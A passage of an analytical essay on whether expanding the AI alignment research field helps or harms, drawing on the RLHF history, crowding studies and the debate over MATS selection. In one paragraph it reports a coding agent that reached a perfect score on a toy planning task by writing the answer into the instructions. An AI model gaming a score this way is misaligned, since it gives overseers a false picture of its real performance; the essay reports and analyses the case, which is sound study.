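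Ngo calls achieving the opposite of one's goal "pessimization". It can happen because an enemy is trying to hurt you, or because your actions help other people who have no such intention. He calls it perverse when an organisation dedicated to some aim causes the reverse. One mechanism he suggests for alignment research is that people judged their work by its supposed marginal effect on the future. There are so many possible futures that anyone can find one in which a well-paid, prestigious project helps, and colleagues were reluctant to challenge powerful people who reasoned this way.

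*“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* objects that ordinary causes explain most of the cases among activist movements, and that it is better to study those causes directly. This is partly fair, because a general tendency to achieve the opposite of one's aims would predict very little unless someone could say when it applies. For alignment, though, Ngo does name ordinary causes. He points to self-serving reasoning and fear of criticising powerful people, which could have had the effects he describes whether or not they need a special name.

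Researchers get little reward for withholding ideas that could advance capabilities. A member of a research group in Prague wrote in reply to Ngo that the group had discussed several ways to get more out of language models in early 2023, including letting them write out their reasoning. The group published none of these ideas and continued with theory. Nobody gave it credit for holding them back, and for a time it had trouble finding money and keeping staff. If funders reward visible results and can't see what researchers withhold, a growing field will tend to favour people who publish useful techniques, even when those techniques advance capabilities.

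Ngo concludes that promoting the field broadly no longer seems defensible. He is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he thinks judging that would take a kind of large-scale reasoning he can't do reliably. His main complaint is that people whose efforts tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals should not be trusted with great power.

In reply, the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check, accepted many of Ngo's examples. He said he would have made most of Christiano's choices himself, and agreed that he should change course if those choices had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had hardly counted the benefits. He said present AI systems could do great damage but mostly don't. They write out a rough account of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor,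 and they are useful for tasks that can't be scored automatically, including some safety research. Ngo attributed most of this to luck and said that nobody could reliably work out what would have happened otherwise.

If nobody can, then it remains unproven whether alignment research has been net negative or net positive. There is good evidence for the narrower claim that it has sped up AI. Irving, who later moved to the UK's AI Security Institute, has written that safety work inside AI companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thought the benefits outweighed the risks in many cases, but found the arguments uncomfortable.

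This history fits poorly with a complaint about diluted quality. Christiano and Irving were among the field's ablest and most influential researchers, and they did this work when the field was small. A weak newcomer is much less likely to invent a technique that attracts billions of dollars. Raising standards would keep out people who waste time, but it would select for the kind of talent that made RLHF work. The number of people in the field still matters somewhat, because large projects need staff and alignment-minded recruits filled some of those jobs. But the harm depended more on which projects and employers people chose than on the field's average ability.

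### False comfort

Research that doesn't speed up AI can still do harm by persuading people that a system is safer than it is. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with measures of general ability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore raise those scores just by building a more capable model, and present the result as progress on safety.

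This gives some support to Yudkowsky's complaint that the field can't recognise real progress. But safety researchers found the problem themselves and proposed keeping only measures they could separate from general ability, which would have been hard for a field with no ability to recognise progress. A more capable model may also be safer in some respects, for instance because it understands instructions better, so a correlation doesn't prove that an improvement is false.

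The difficulty has continued in newer systems. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes how the researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell asked a coding agent to improve the instructions for a toy planning program. The agent reached a perfect score by writing the answer into the instructions. Hadfield-Menell explained that developers train models on goals that a computer can score, and models pursue those goals at the expense of what people want. He said that he and the safety field had been slow to take this seriously.

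The agent's trick was easy to spot because it was a toy problem. On a harder problem, a safety researcher who reports a perfect score may not know how the model got it. Inexperienced researchers are presumably more likely to miss such a trick, so weaker research plausibly does more harm here, unlike in the history of RLHF. How much more depends on whether anyone acts on the result. A false result in a student project may mislead nobody, but the same mistake in a company's release tests could lead the company to release a dangerous system.

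### Which premises depend on how hard alignment is

Whether research is misdirected depends on what it would take to solve alignment. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, has drawn the possibilities on a scale of difficulty that runs from trivial, through building a steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (a famously hard question in theoretical computer science), to impossible.

If alignment is like making steam engines safe, many ordinary researchers can help by testing parts, fixing faults and adding precautions, and what Mowshowitz calls fake research would be a large part of the solution. If it is like solving P versus NP, progress may depend almost entirely on a new idea that few people could have, and thousands of competent papers might contribute nothing. Mowshowitz's claims that few people grasp the problem and that the rest avoid it are therefore mostly claims about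 how hard alignment is.

Other parts of his argument depend much less on how hard alignment is. RLHF made chatbots more useful, and newcomers copy the people around them, whether alignment is easy or hard. Difficulty does affect how much the acceleration matters, because losing six months does little harm if the problem is nearly solved but a great deal if researchers still lack the main idea. It also affects Kidd's exchange rate, which depends on a median safety recruit being able to solve problems worth solving.

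A LessWrong post from early 2026 placed alignment on Olah's scale above steam-engine safety and probably below Apollo. With help from AI models, the writer estimated that steam-engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, that rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million, and that AI safety had so far received between 3,600 and 27,000. The writer guessed that the work was 10 to 20 percent done and wanted the field's growth rate to more than double. The numbers are very rough, but they illustrate how directly views about recruiting depend on views about difficulty. Someone who accepts these estimates will consider a few hundred extra researchers far too few, while Mowshowitz, who thought alignment much harder, thought even 25 might be a mistake.

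Events up to late 2026 have weakened some of Yudkowsky's premises. Ngo, who is critical of mainstream alignment research, thinks Christiano was right to expect AI to improve much more gradually than Yudkowsky had predicted. Gradual improvement gives researchers more chances to see their methods fail before a failure is fatal. There are also some signs of progress by the field's own standards. A commenter on *the ai people have been right a lot* pointed out that interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model, can now identify misalignment in some tests. Another commenter there doubted that the AI safety community had made this research start earlier or grow faster.

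None of this rules out that alignment is very hard. *AGI Ruin* predicted that many of the worst problems would first appear in systems already capable of killing everyone, so Yudkowsky would also expect weaker systems to behave well. The evidence that alignment work speeds up AI has also grown stronger since 2022. A reader who thinks alignment is very hard can still believe that most new researchers will do harm, but has to base more of the case on problems that nobody has yet been able to observe.

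## Whether more people slow a field down

People whose own research does no harm can still reduce a field's output by getting in other people's way. This is the crowding cost in the formula for total output. Critics of growth usually have three mechanisms in mind: newcomers use up experienced people's time, large groups settle on safe views that everyone shares, and people start aiming for things they can count, such as published papers, when the quality of work is hard to judge.

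All three came up in a 2022 exchange on the EA Forum about whether alignment could use 10,000 researchers. The opening post estimated that about 150 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, half of McAleese's estimate for that year, and called for tens of thousands of researchers over several decades. Its author reasoned that most breakthroughs come after thousands of scientists have spent decades on a problem, so slow progress in such a small field was no reason to despair.

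A commenter who had interviewed leading alignment researchers disagreed. Many of them had complained that their research environment got worse as people with less context joined. The commenter thought most of the people with a real chance of making progress were busy dealing with newcomers. Companies with a hard technical problem assign their best people to it and support them well, and they rarely assign 10,000 people. In the commenter's view, nobody knew how to put that many people to work on alignment.

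The post's author replied that 10,000 people wouldn't all need to be in one organisation. They could work alone or in hundreds of groups, each person dealing with the usual number of colleagues, and more groups would try more ideas. The author accepted that the field couldn't yet absorb so many people usefully, and the critic accepted that some way of organising research might scale much better. They still disagreed about whether the hundreds of groups would really be separate. The critic thought they wouldn't be, because most people need structure, mentorship and a community before they can do any alignment work.

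### How many newcomers the field can train

Later evidence supports the critic on mentorship. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described plenty of talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the mentoring suffers, and money doesn't change that. Organisations therefore look for people who need hardly any supervision, which shuts out promising candidates who need more. Some of the larger organisations, though, had room for more people but couldn't get the posts approved.

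The interviewees had mostly seen AI coding tools worsen the shortage rather than ease it by letting juniors do more without help. Senior engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while juniors often accept it and build something that others have to rewrite. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical execution and more people with the judgement to direct AI systems and check their work. A junior now has to be better than before to be worth a mentor's time.

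MATS describes these findings as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and it did fewer interviews about governance than about technical work. As one reader pointed out, it hasn't formally checked how accurate the predictions in its similar 2024 report were. But training juniors is MATS's main work, so it has little reason to exaggerate how hard it is to find them jobs.

A shortage of mentors limits how fast a field can grow more than how large it can get, because some juniors become mentors themselves. Suppose each mentor can train two juniors a year and one junior in ten eventually becomes a mentor. Even if those juniors became mentors immediately, the number of mentors could grow by at most 20 percent a year, and a tenfold increase would take nearly 13 years. For a tenfold increase in eight years, the period Kidd considered, about one junior in six would have to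 become a mentor.

The field may already be close to the limit of how many newcomers it can mentor. McAleese's 2025 count includes 600 technical staff. If a quarter of them could mentor, each would have at least 13 of the 2,000 or more research fellows expected in 2026. With three-month fellowships, that means more than three fellows at a time, all year round. The real load is probably lighter, since McAleese seems to have missed many people, but it would have to be several times lighter before mentors had much time to spare.

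Newcomers also learn from colleagues who aren't their formal mentors. A member of the EA community proposed a rough model in which newcomers pick up a group's knowledge and habits faster when the gap between them and the group is wide and there are many existing members for each newcomer. The writer compared recruiting to blackjack, in which a player wants a high total but loses everything by going over 21. Growing too slowly does a little harm each year, but growing too fast could permanently replace the group's culture. When someone asked why a lower average should matter if the total was still rising, the writer answered that trust and good discussion would disappear, and that further recruiting would then only enlarge the group that had replaced the old one. That could happen, but the model doesn't show how fast a group would have to grow for it to happen.

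### What happens when researchers arrive suddenly

Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), studied a case where the newcomers were excellent, so any loss came from crowding rather than weak work. Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation for decades and specialised in different areas from Americans. In the 1980s they published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 papers in statistics for every American one. Of the Soviet mathematicians, 336 moved after 1992 to the United States, where Borjas and Doran counted 29,392 active mathematicians. Hardly anyone had foreseen the Soviet collapse, so Americans hadn't chosen their specialities with it in mind. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans whose work overlapped heavily with Soviet work to Americans whose work didn't.

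The American mathematicians whose research overlapped most with the émigrés' published less after the émigrés came. They were also less likely to write a very highly cited paper, and the weaker ones more often moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The émigrés, some of them outstanding mathematicians, published enough to keep the country's total output about the same. Citations may have risen slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

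The number of jobs had barely changed. Between the academic years 1990–91 and 1994–95, full-time faculty with doctorates in the mathematics departments that grant PhDs rose from 6,008 to 6,147, but their number fell at the leading departments. Mathematicians who lost out to a Soviet émigré often ended up in jobs with more teaching or on Wall Street, which left them less time for research. Some individuals still benefited. Persi Diaconis at Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it, before he found a Soviet visitor who knew the relevant work.

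An earlier migration, of Jewish chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States, increased US patenting in their research fields. *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention*, by Moser, Voena and Waldinger, compares those fields with the fields of other German chemists and finds that patenting by US inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields. The extra patents came from new people the émigrés attracted, while the inventors already working there didn't become more productive.

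The same kind of shock can leave total output flat or raise it a good deal, probably depending on whether the field has room for more people. Alignment is somewhere in between. Its jobs have multiplied since 2022, unlike those in American mathematics, but it now trains far more people each year than it adds jobs. Neither study gives much evidence that newcomers will make existing researchers more productive.

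Over longer periods, larger fields do produce more. Dong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields*, compared hundreds of subfields in physics and mathematics and 129 in economics. They fitted the equation

papers = constant × (authors)^β

A β of 1 means that the number of papers rises in proportion to the number of authors. The estimated β was about 1.04 for physics, 1.07 for mathematics and 1.01 for economics, so a subfield with ten times as many authors published between 10 and 12 times as many papers. This small excess disappears when every appearance of an author's name counts separately, because papers in larger subfields have more authors. By either count, the number of papers grows roughly in proportion to the size of the subfield, but the critic of 10,000 researchers distrusts measures such as paper counts.

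Computer chips offer a better measure of results, since anyone can check how many components fit on one. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher now contributes far less to the pace, but companies have kept it up by hiring more of them.

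### Whether large fields ignore new ideas

The critic in the 2022 exchange thought conformity could cancel out growth of many orders of magnitude. The critic's main example was COVID-19. More countries and research communities could try something new in 2020 than in any earlier pandemic, yet most governments adopted similar policies, and many authorities rejected unusual experiments, such as infecting volunteers on purpose to test vaccines. Another commenter pointed to Sweden, which had no lockdown, as an exception. The critic also granted that scientific innovation had probably been greater than in earlier pandemics. That weakens the example, because alignment research is more like the science than the policy. Alignment researchers also can't forbid an experiment the way governments can. They can only refuse to fund it or to hire the person who proposes it, though that may be enough to stop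 it in a field with few funders.

The two sides also disagreed about the recent history of alignment. One commenter saw an explosion of new groups and research agendas. The critic agreed about the groups but thought nearly all the agendas were at least five years old, some in modified form. The post's author suggested causes other than the field's size. Newcomers might have learned to defer to their mentors, or found it easier to join an agenda now that some existed. The critic's friends might also have become more pessimistic, in which case every new idea would look bad to them.

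The best statistical evidence for the critic comes from Chu and Evans, who studied 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects from 1960 to 2014. They proposed two reasons why publishing very many papers might hold back new ideas. Overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of a paper by relating it to famous ones, so authors avoid ideas that don't fit. New ideas also compete for attention, and if too many arrive at once, none may get enough to spread through the field.

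The citation patterns fit this account. The ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers changed less from one year to the next in larger fields. The correlation between consecutive years' rankings, where 1 means the order never changed, was 0.25 in fields publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields publishing 100,000. As electrical engineering grew from 10,000 to 100,000 papers a year, the share of citations going to the top 1 percent of papers rose from 8.6 to 16.7 percent, while the bottom half's share fell from 43.7 percent to a little over 20 percent.

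Chu and Evans also used a disruption index, which runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores high if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, which suggests it made the older work unnecessary, and low if they cite both. The last column of the table gives the number of highly disruptive papers a year, calculated by multiplying their figures.

| Papers per year in the field | Share with a score above 0 | Share among the most disruptive 5% of all papers | Number among that 5% |
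|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

As a field grows, the share of its papers that are disruptive falls sharply, but the number of disruptive papers keeps rising. That number quadruples when the field first grows tenfold, but rises by only two thirds when it grows tenfold again. If the index measures what it should, very large fields get poor returns from further growth, but growth doesn't reduce the amount of disruptive work they produce.

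A field's size may also matter less than these comparisons suggest. Fields tend to grow as they age, and an old field might have a settled list of classics however many people work in it. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans adjusted for subject and year, and found that a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The unadjusted figures imply an increase of about 0.25, so a little over a third of the association remains. They also found that in electrical engineering the same authors cite famous papers more often when the field is larger, which suggests that crowding changes how people read. But they couldn't rule out that a fruitful set of classics appeared first and drew people in.

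The disruption index is now in dispute. In 2023 Michael Park and colleagues used it to argue that science had become much less disruptive since the 1950s. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* describes a critique by Vincent Holst and colleagues that *Nature* published in August 2026. Around 970,000 papers in Park's data had the maximum score, most of them because the database listed no references for them. Holst's team checked a random sample and found that 93 percent of the papers did have references. The error was more common in older work, which made the past look more disruptive than it was. According to VUB (2026), Holst's university in Brussels, almost all of the decline disappears when the error is corrected.

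Park's team replied the same day. According to INSEAD, Park's business school, they reran the analysis with their critics' data and method and still found a large decline. They also found that one in five items in the critics' data were non-research items such as obituaries and children's books. Others object to the index itself. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that growth in citations distorts it, and Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject it as a measure of innovation.

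Citation inflation is a particular problem for Chu and Evans. As the literature grows and reference lists get longer, a later paper is more likely to cite both a given paper and its sources, so scores on the index could fall in large fields even if the ideas were as new as ever. But only two of their six predictions use the index, and the evidence on rankings and citation shares doesn't depend on it.

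Some older findings also appear to contradict that evidence. Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, found that citations had become more evenly spread over time. But they counted only the citations a paper received in its first two or five years, while Chu and Evans counted citations to papers of any age. Citations to recent papers could become more evenly spread while the old classics remain the most cited.

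If each of McAleese's 600 technical staff published one paper a year, the alignment field would produce fewer than two papers a day, and one determined person could read all the abstracts. The field would be below the smallest size in the table. Growing tenfold would put it in the range where Chu and Evans found a marked drop in the share of disruptive papers, but adding a few hundred people would not. But many alignment papers also compete for readers in machine learning, and artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data. It is already so large that a few hundred more people would make little difference.

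So if alignment researchers are conforming, the volume of papers is probably not the main cause. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* found that biologists neglect highly promising genes that they could study with existing technology, and it suggests possible reasons that include grants and the career prospects of junior researchers. Those pressures can affect a field of a thousand people just as much, especially if most of them are on short grants.

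### Why people choose easy problems

Start-ups can measure their success in money, at least in the long run, but the critic of having 10,000 researchers thought alignment had no such measure. The critic expected a large field to repeat what happened in cognitive psychology, where researchers chased statistically significant results and learned little from them.

Wentworth, who had asked for distillers in 2022, described how more people could slow the field down in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He thought most of the field was "streetlighting", after the story of the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his example, two graduates, Alice and Bob, enter the field through a training programme or a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its makers can't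 check. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge. He produces some small results, feels he is making progress and gets more funding. If this happens across the field, most of the people who stay will be those who, like Bob, work on problems that yield small results, whether or not those problems matter.

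A third newcomer, Carol, sees the hard part of her problem, has no idea how to begin, and turns back to something easier within seconds. She can always justify this afterwards, for example by saying her work will help with present systems, and her colleagues treat the work as useful. Wentworth thought AI companies similarly adopt whichever safety theory is most favorable to building AI quickly.

He blamed recruiting through EA student clubs, which in his view brought in fairly ordinary science students from ordinary universities. He thought progress on the hard problems required roughly the ability and knowledge of a physicist a few years past the doctorate, and he had found no substitute for years of technical study. He wanted to recruit such people and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. His proposal is close to the other side's idea of hundreds of separate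 groups, but with much stricter entry requirements.

Wentworth openly assumed that most of the field was streetlighting. A later reviewer on LessWrong thought much of the behavior he criticized was sensible, because people should work on problems where they can make progress. The reviewer also said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants, and that in many fields most work is poor but a few people do good work. Another reviewer found his account of flinching and his criticism of recruiting insightful, but thought researchers with good taste could do great work by following their curiosity.

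Even if the account is right, growth reduces work on hard problems only if people like Bob make it harder for people like Alice to find support or each other. Wentworth argued that they do, in a discussion of government funding. He thought that the median researcher, rather than the best, decides which work gets admired in a field. In his view, a little bad work does no harm, but with enough of it, good researchers can't find each other and newcomers start their careers on the wrong problems.

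### Machine learning as a counterexample

Someone in that discussion pointed to machine learning, which is huge, gets a lot of public money and still makes good progress. The commenter suggested that this is because experiments quickly show whether a method works and because the top conferences reject most submissions (NeurIPS accepts about a quarter).

Artificial intelligence is a counterexample to the idea that size alone stops a field. Chu and Evans's data includes it among the large subjects with entrenched classics, so a field can progress rapidly while its most famous papers stay the same. They acknowledged something similar in molecular biology, where the same 1976 paper has been the most cited every year since 1982, yet the field has not stagnated. Their data ends in 2014, however, before most of the recent growth in machine learning, and much of the progress since then has come from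 greater computing power rather than more researchers.

Of the two explanations, fast feedback seems more important. Rejecting three quarters of papers helps only if reviewers can tell which quarter to keep. A blog post on Chu and Evans's paper, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), gave deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR as examples of ideas that spread quickly in large fields because a small laboratory could try them and see that they worked. The writer expected new theories to spread much less easily. Brain research may be an example. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* quotes a complaint that tens of thousands of brain researchers have produced no major new concept of how the brain works in over half a century. It adds that their findings are often replicable, so checking individual results more carefully wouldn't be enough.

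Parts of alignment research, such as interpretability and experiments on present-day models, also have fast feedback, and there the comparison with machine learning is fair. Wentworth accepted that such work can provide useful foundations. But he objected that a problem people can see coming hardly needs research to stop it, so a field drawn to problems that give good feedback will neglect the most dangerous ones. This is persuasive if dangerous failures give little warning. If AI systems first fail in small and visible ways, as Christiano's more gradual picture would suggest, then many of the important problems do give good feedback, and a larger field would solve them faster.

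Wentworth did not think crowding alone would make growth harmful. Asked about $100 billion a year of government money for alignment, he was fairly confident that it would achieve at most a tenth of what one would estimate by simple multiplication, but unsure whether the result would be good or bad overall. He expected clear harm only when he included the money's effect on AI capabilities.

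## Whether selection can keep standards up, and what trainees go on to do

A larger field could keep most of its gains if it turned away people who would waste mentors' time or do misdirected work. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd argues that courses and outreach can attract anyone, as long as grantmakers, forum moderators and later programmes, such as MATS and the technical training course ARENA, do the filtering. He expects a larger field to do more good in total even if its average researcher gets worse.

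Oliver Habryka runs the organisation behind LessWrong and so would have to operate one of these filters. He thinks they would fail because rejected people would feel cheated and would either learn to please the judges or try to corrupt the field's judgement. He compared this to elite universities, where he sees pressure to lower admission standards and inflate grades. Kidd answered that MATS had raised its standards with every programme for four years, and that he felt little pressure from rejected applicants. He acknowledged that such pressure might come later, or might affect the whole field more than any one programme.

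Habryka gave no example from AI safety of rejected people lowering a standard, and some of them leave the field instead. A reader of *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* described employers who get 300 to 500 applications for each job and turn down many people about as capable as the one they hire. Some of those people eventually get discouraged and find work in other fields. There is better evidence for the milder half of Habryka's argument, that applicants learn to please the judges.

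Another commenter pointed out that Kidd's filters come late. Beginners develop by talking to good peers in local groups, where hardly anyone screens recruits. If weak recruits fill those groups, fewer people will become good enough for MATS to select. More applications also take up skilled people's time and force them to make harsher cuts, which lose some good candidates.

A field-builder who mostly agreed with Kidd compared AI safety to investment banks and trading firms, which seem to hire well even though they also attract crowds of applicants who tailor themselves to the selection process. But the field-builder granted that AI safety often has much worse feedback about whether someone is doing useful work. A third commenter thought that AI safety nonprofits get their feedback mainly from funders, AI companies and the Bay Area's sense of what is prestigious. If so, a strict and accurate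 filter could still select people for the wrong qualities.

### The market for lemons

Habryka's argument draws on adverse selection, an idea from economics that he had explained the same week in *Paranoia* (2025). Sellers of used cars know which ones are faulty (the "lemons"), but buyers don't, so buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. As they leave the market, the average car gets worse and buyers offer even less, until in the extreme case only lemons are left.

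The same thing could happen with grants. Suppose 100 strong researchers apply to a funder. Each would do work worth $100,000 to it, and none will accept less than $80,000, because they have other offers. Some weak researchers also apply. Each would do work worth $20,000 and would accept $10,000. If the funder can't tell the two groups apart, it can't pay each applicant more than the average value of their work without losing money. With 33 weak applicants, that average is slightly over $80,000 and everyone accepts. With 34, it falls just below $80,000 and all 100 strong researchers leave. The field loses their work even though the weak applicants haven't taken up anyone's time or published anything harmful.

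The usual remedy is to test applicants, as a buyer would inspect a used car. If a perfect test cost $2,000 per applicant, the funder could pay each strong researcher $80,000 and gain $2 million from the 100 grants before testing costs. Testing 134 applicants would cost $268,000, leaving a gain of about $1.7 million, but testing 1,000 would use up the whole gain. A cheaper test that lets some weak applicants through can also work, but with 300 weak applicants, it would have to reject at least 267 of them, or 89 percent, for the strong researchers to stay.

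Habryka worries more that the inspections will become unreliable. In his story, the man selling the bad cars also owns an inspection business and another business that certifies the inspectors. The nearest equivalents to these inspections in AI safety are probably references, publication counts and places on earlier programmes, all of which ambitious people can collect without being good at the work.

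A fellowship isn't quite like this market, because its stipend doesn't fall when the average applicant gets worse, though its reputation might. Kidd has said that the best candidates would presumably skip MATS if an organisation offered them a job straight away. If employers came to trust the programme less, strong candidates would have less reason to apply. MATS still gets more applications every year, but that doesn't show whether the strongest candidates are applying.

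MATS has also tried to discourage unsuitable people from applying, which takes far less effort than testing them. Kidd wrote in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* that MATS deliberately paid much less than an AI industry internship and used an application that required serious thought about AI safety. It advertised mainly through channels that people worried about AI already used. This works as long as a place is worth more to someone who cares about the danger than to someone who wants a career in AI. As MATS becomes better known, a place becomes more valuable to both, and low pay deters fewer careerists.

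### Whether MATS has kept its standards

MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3 percent in summer 2025, or about 7 percent of those who completed every stage. It accepted all prospective mentors in summer 2022 and 27 percent for winter 2026. Kidd also reported that technical ability had risen consistently, judging by mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a standard programming test.

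Habryka replied that his theory predicts a falling acceptance rate, because the rate drops as more people seek places to advance their careers, whether or not those admitted are any better. Kidd agreed that the figures alone weren't evidence against this. Applications to MATS have been growing by a factor of 1.8 each year. With a fixed number of places, three years of that growth would cut a 33 percent acceptance rate to below 6 percent, even if the applicants were no better than before.

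Habryka guessed that mentors' ratings of MATS fellows had gone up because MATS had taken on more mentors who mainly wanted machine-learning skill, and had got better at supplying it. Kidd said this was basically correct and considered it a strength of the programme. More recent data doesn't show much of a rise, though. MATS (2026), an analysis of the programme's selection data, put the average rating at between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of the sixth to ninth cohorts, with 25 to 35 percent of fellows counted as high quality. Kidd may have been thinking of earlier cohorts. Fellows could also have improved without their ratings rising, if mentors now expect more of them.

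Habryka was most concerned about what participants understood. He claimed that by the end of a programme half of them couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk, and that their eyes glazed over when he talked about strategy. Kidd disagreed, based on his own experience. But he thought that, compared with three years earlier, the average participant spent much more time on experiments relative to reading about strategy, and he was glad of it.

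One commenter who had attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had gone down slightly. The fourth had a few very impressive people, more than the eighth, but also more very incompetent ones. Most of the eighth cohort were very concerned about existential risk, but some seemed never to have thought about it. This is only one person's impression, and it doesn't fully support either side. It is consistent with a selection process that has got better at excluding weak candidates but not at finding exceptional ones. Such a change could hurt research that depends on a few outstanding people, even if the average rose.

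Another commenter suggested a simpler cause. The first cohorts could draw on people who had been interested in AI safety for years and were waiting for something like MATS. Once those people had taken part, later and larger cohorts had to include more newcomers. No admissions process can undo that, though teaching might make up for some of it.

Kidd judges fellows by whether they can do good machine-learning research and whether mentors want to work with them, while Habryka judges them by whether they understand the danger well enough to tell which research is worth doing. Fellows can get better by the first standard while getting worse by the second. Kidd's standard seems reasonable for someone who will join a team with an experienced leader. But his post called for more founders, and Habryka's standard matters more for them because a founder has to choose the direction for everyone else.

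A MATS mentor in the same discussion thought that wanting to understand how intelligence works mattered more than caring about existential risk, but didn't see much sign of that either. Most projects at the latest poster session looked shallow to the mentor, who thought this was partly because fellows' careers benefit most from projects that others can easily assess, even when their mentors would rather they spent the time thinking. For the next cohort, the mentor had picked people who would be happy to sit and think for the whole programme.

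### How much an application can reveal

For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers. Reading every application for 15 minutes would take one person 550 hours. MATS had language models score applicants in the first two stages, and the research teams ranked those who got through. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, staff at other programmes are often sceptical of letting AI review applications, except to reject obviously unsuitable applicants.

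MATS has checked whether earlier selection methods predicted how well fellows did. The table combines results from MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* and *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. A correlation of 1 would mean coding scores predicted mentors' ratings perfectly, and 0 would mean they didn't predict them at all.

| Cohort | Chance that an admitted applicant had a higher coding score than a rejected one | Correlation of coding score with mentor's overall rating | Correlation of coding score with mentor's rating for commitment to the mission | Share of variation in mentor ratings that application data explained |
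|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7th | 71% | −0.11 | −0.29 | 8% |
| 8th | 70% | −0.18 | −0.33 | 34% |
| 9th | 78% | +0.02 | −0.14 | 26% |

Applicants with high coding scores were more likely to get in, but their mentors judged them no better than the other participants. They also seemed slightly less committed to the mission. This pattern fits Habryka's view, but selection alone could also produce it. Applicants with poor coding scores get in only if they have some other strength, such as a long history of interest in AI safety. Among those admitted, the weaker coders will therefore tend to be more committed, even if the two traits are unrelated among all applicants. Any correlation is also harder to find when most people with low scores have been screened out.

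Between 66 and 92 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings came from things the application data didn't capture, such as the project or how well the fellow and mentor got on. Each estimate uses fewer than 70 fellows, so the differences between cohorts may not mean much. MATS concluded it should drop the coding test or give it less weight. That is somewhat encouraging for Kidd, since it shows that a programme can find and remove a bad filter. But by then the test had influenced admission to at least three cohorts.

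Judging people in person isn't easy either. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), by the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters, cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers, made early on and again in hindsight. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings often moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. The two who turned out strongest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". A programme that admitted only the top few percent would probably have rejected both.

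Some applicants try to get around the tests. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a test with a separate grade, "Cheated", for people who misused AI tools. People who reapply after a rejection do better than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them pass the early stages. The gap is much smaller among those who reach the final stage. Reapplicants may have learned how to pass the early screens, as Habryka would expect, or they may have become better researchers. Or perhaps only the more promising people reapply.

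Selection probably works best at screening out clearly unprepared people, who would otherwise take up a lot of mentors' time. It helps much less against the harm that came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the researchers who developed it would have passed any test of ability. To guard against that, a programme would need to know what applicants will choose to work on years later. MATS does look at motivation, scoring how far applicants have already engaged with AI safety and how they rank the risks, according to its *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*. But applicants can find out which answers MATS prefers.

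A commenter who criticised MATS's choice of mentors also thought it had dropped two people who worked on the real problems of alignment, while taking on many who worked on easy and useless ones. Kidd replied that a committee of experts had made a difficult decision, based partly on feedback from past participants. The commenter later praised MATS as the best-run organisation they had encountered, and said their real disagreement was with most of the field. People who disagree about which research is useful will also disagree about whether a selection process works, even when it is run carefully.

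### Where trainees end up

If selection and training work, the results should show in what trainees do afterwards. MATS announced in 2026 that 80 percent of the alumni who finished before 2025 worked directly in AI safety or security, and that 10 percent had co-founded start-ups in the field. Kidd estimated that about 2 percent worked on capabilities at the leading AI companies. Another 22 percent of alumni worked on safety at for-profit companies, which some critics would count as a harm.

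The 2 percent figure excludes capabilities work elsewhere. MATS has also reported eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities, and if that ratio applies to the same people, about 10 percent of alumni do some kind of capabilities work. A 2024 survey of alumni found only 1.4 percent. More alumni may have moved into capabilities since then, or the survey may have undercounted them, since only 46 percent of alumni answered and those working in capabilities may have been less willing to reply.

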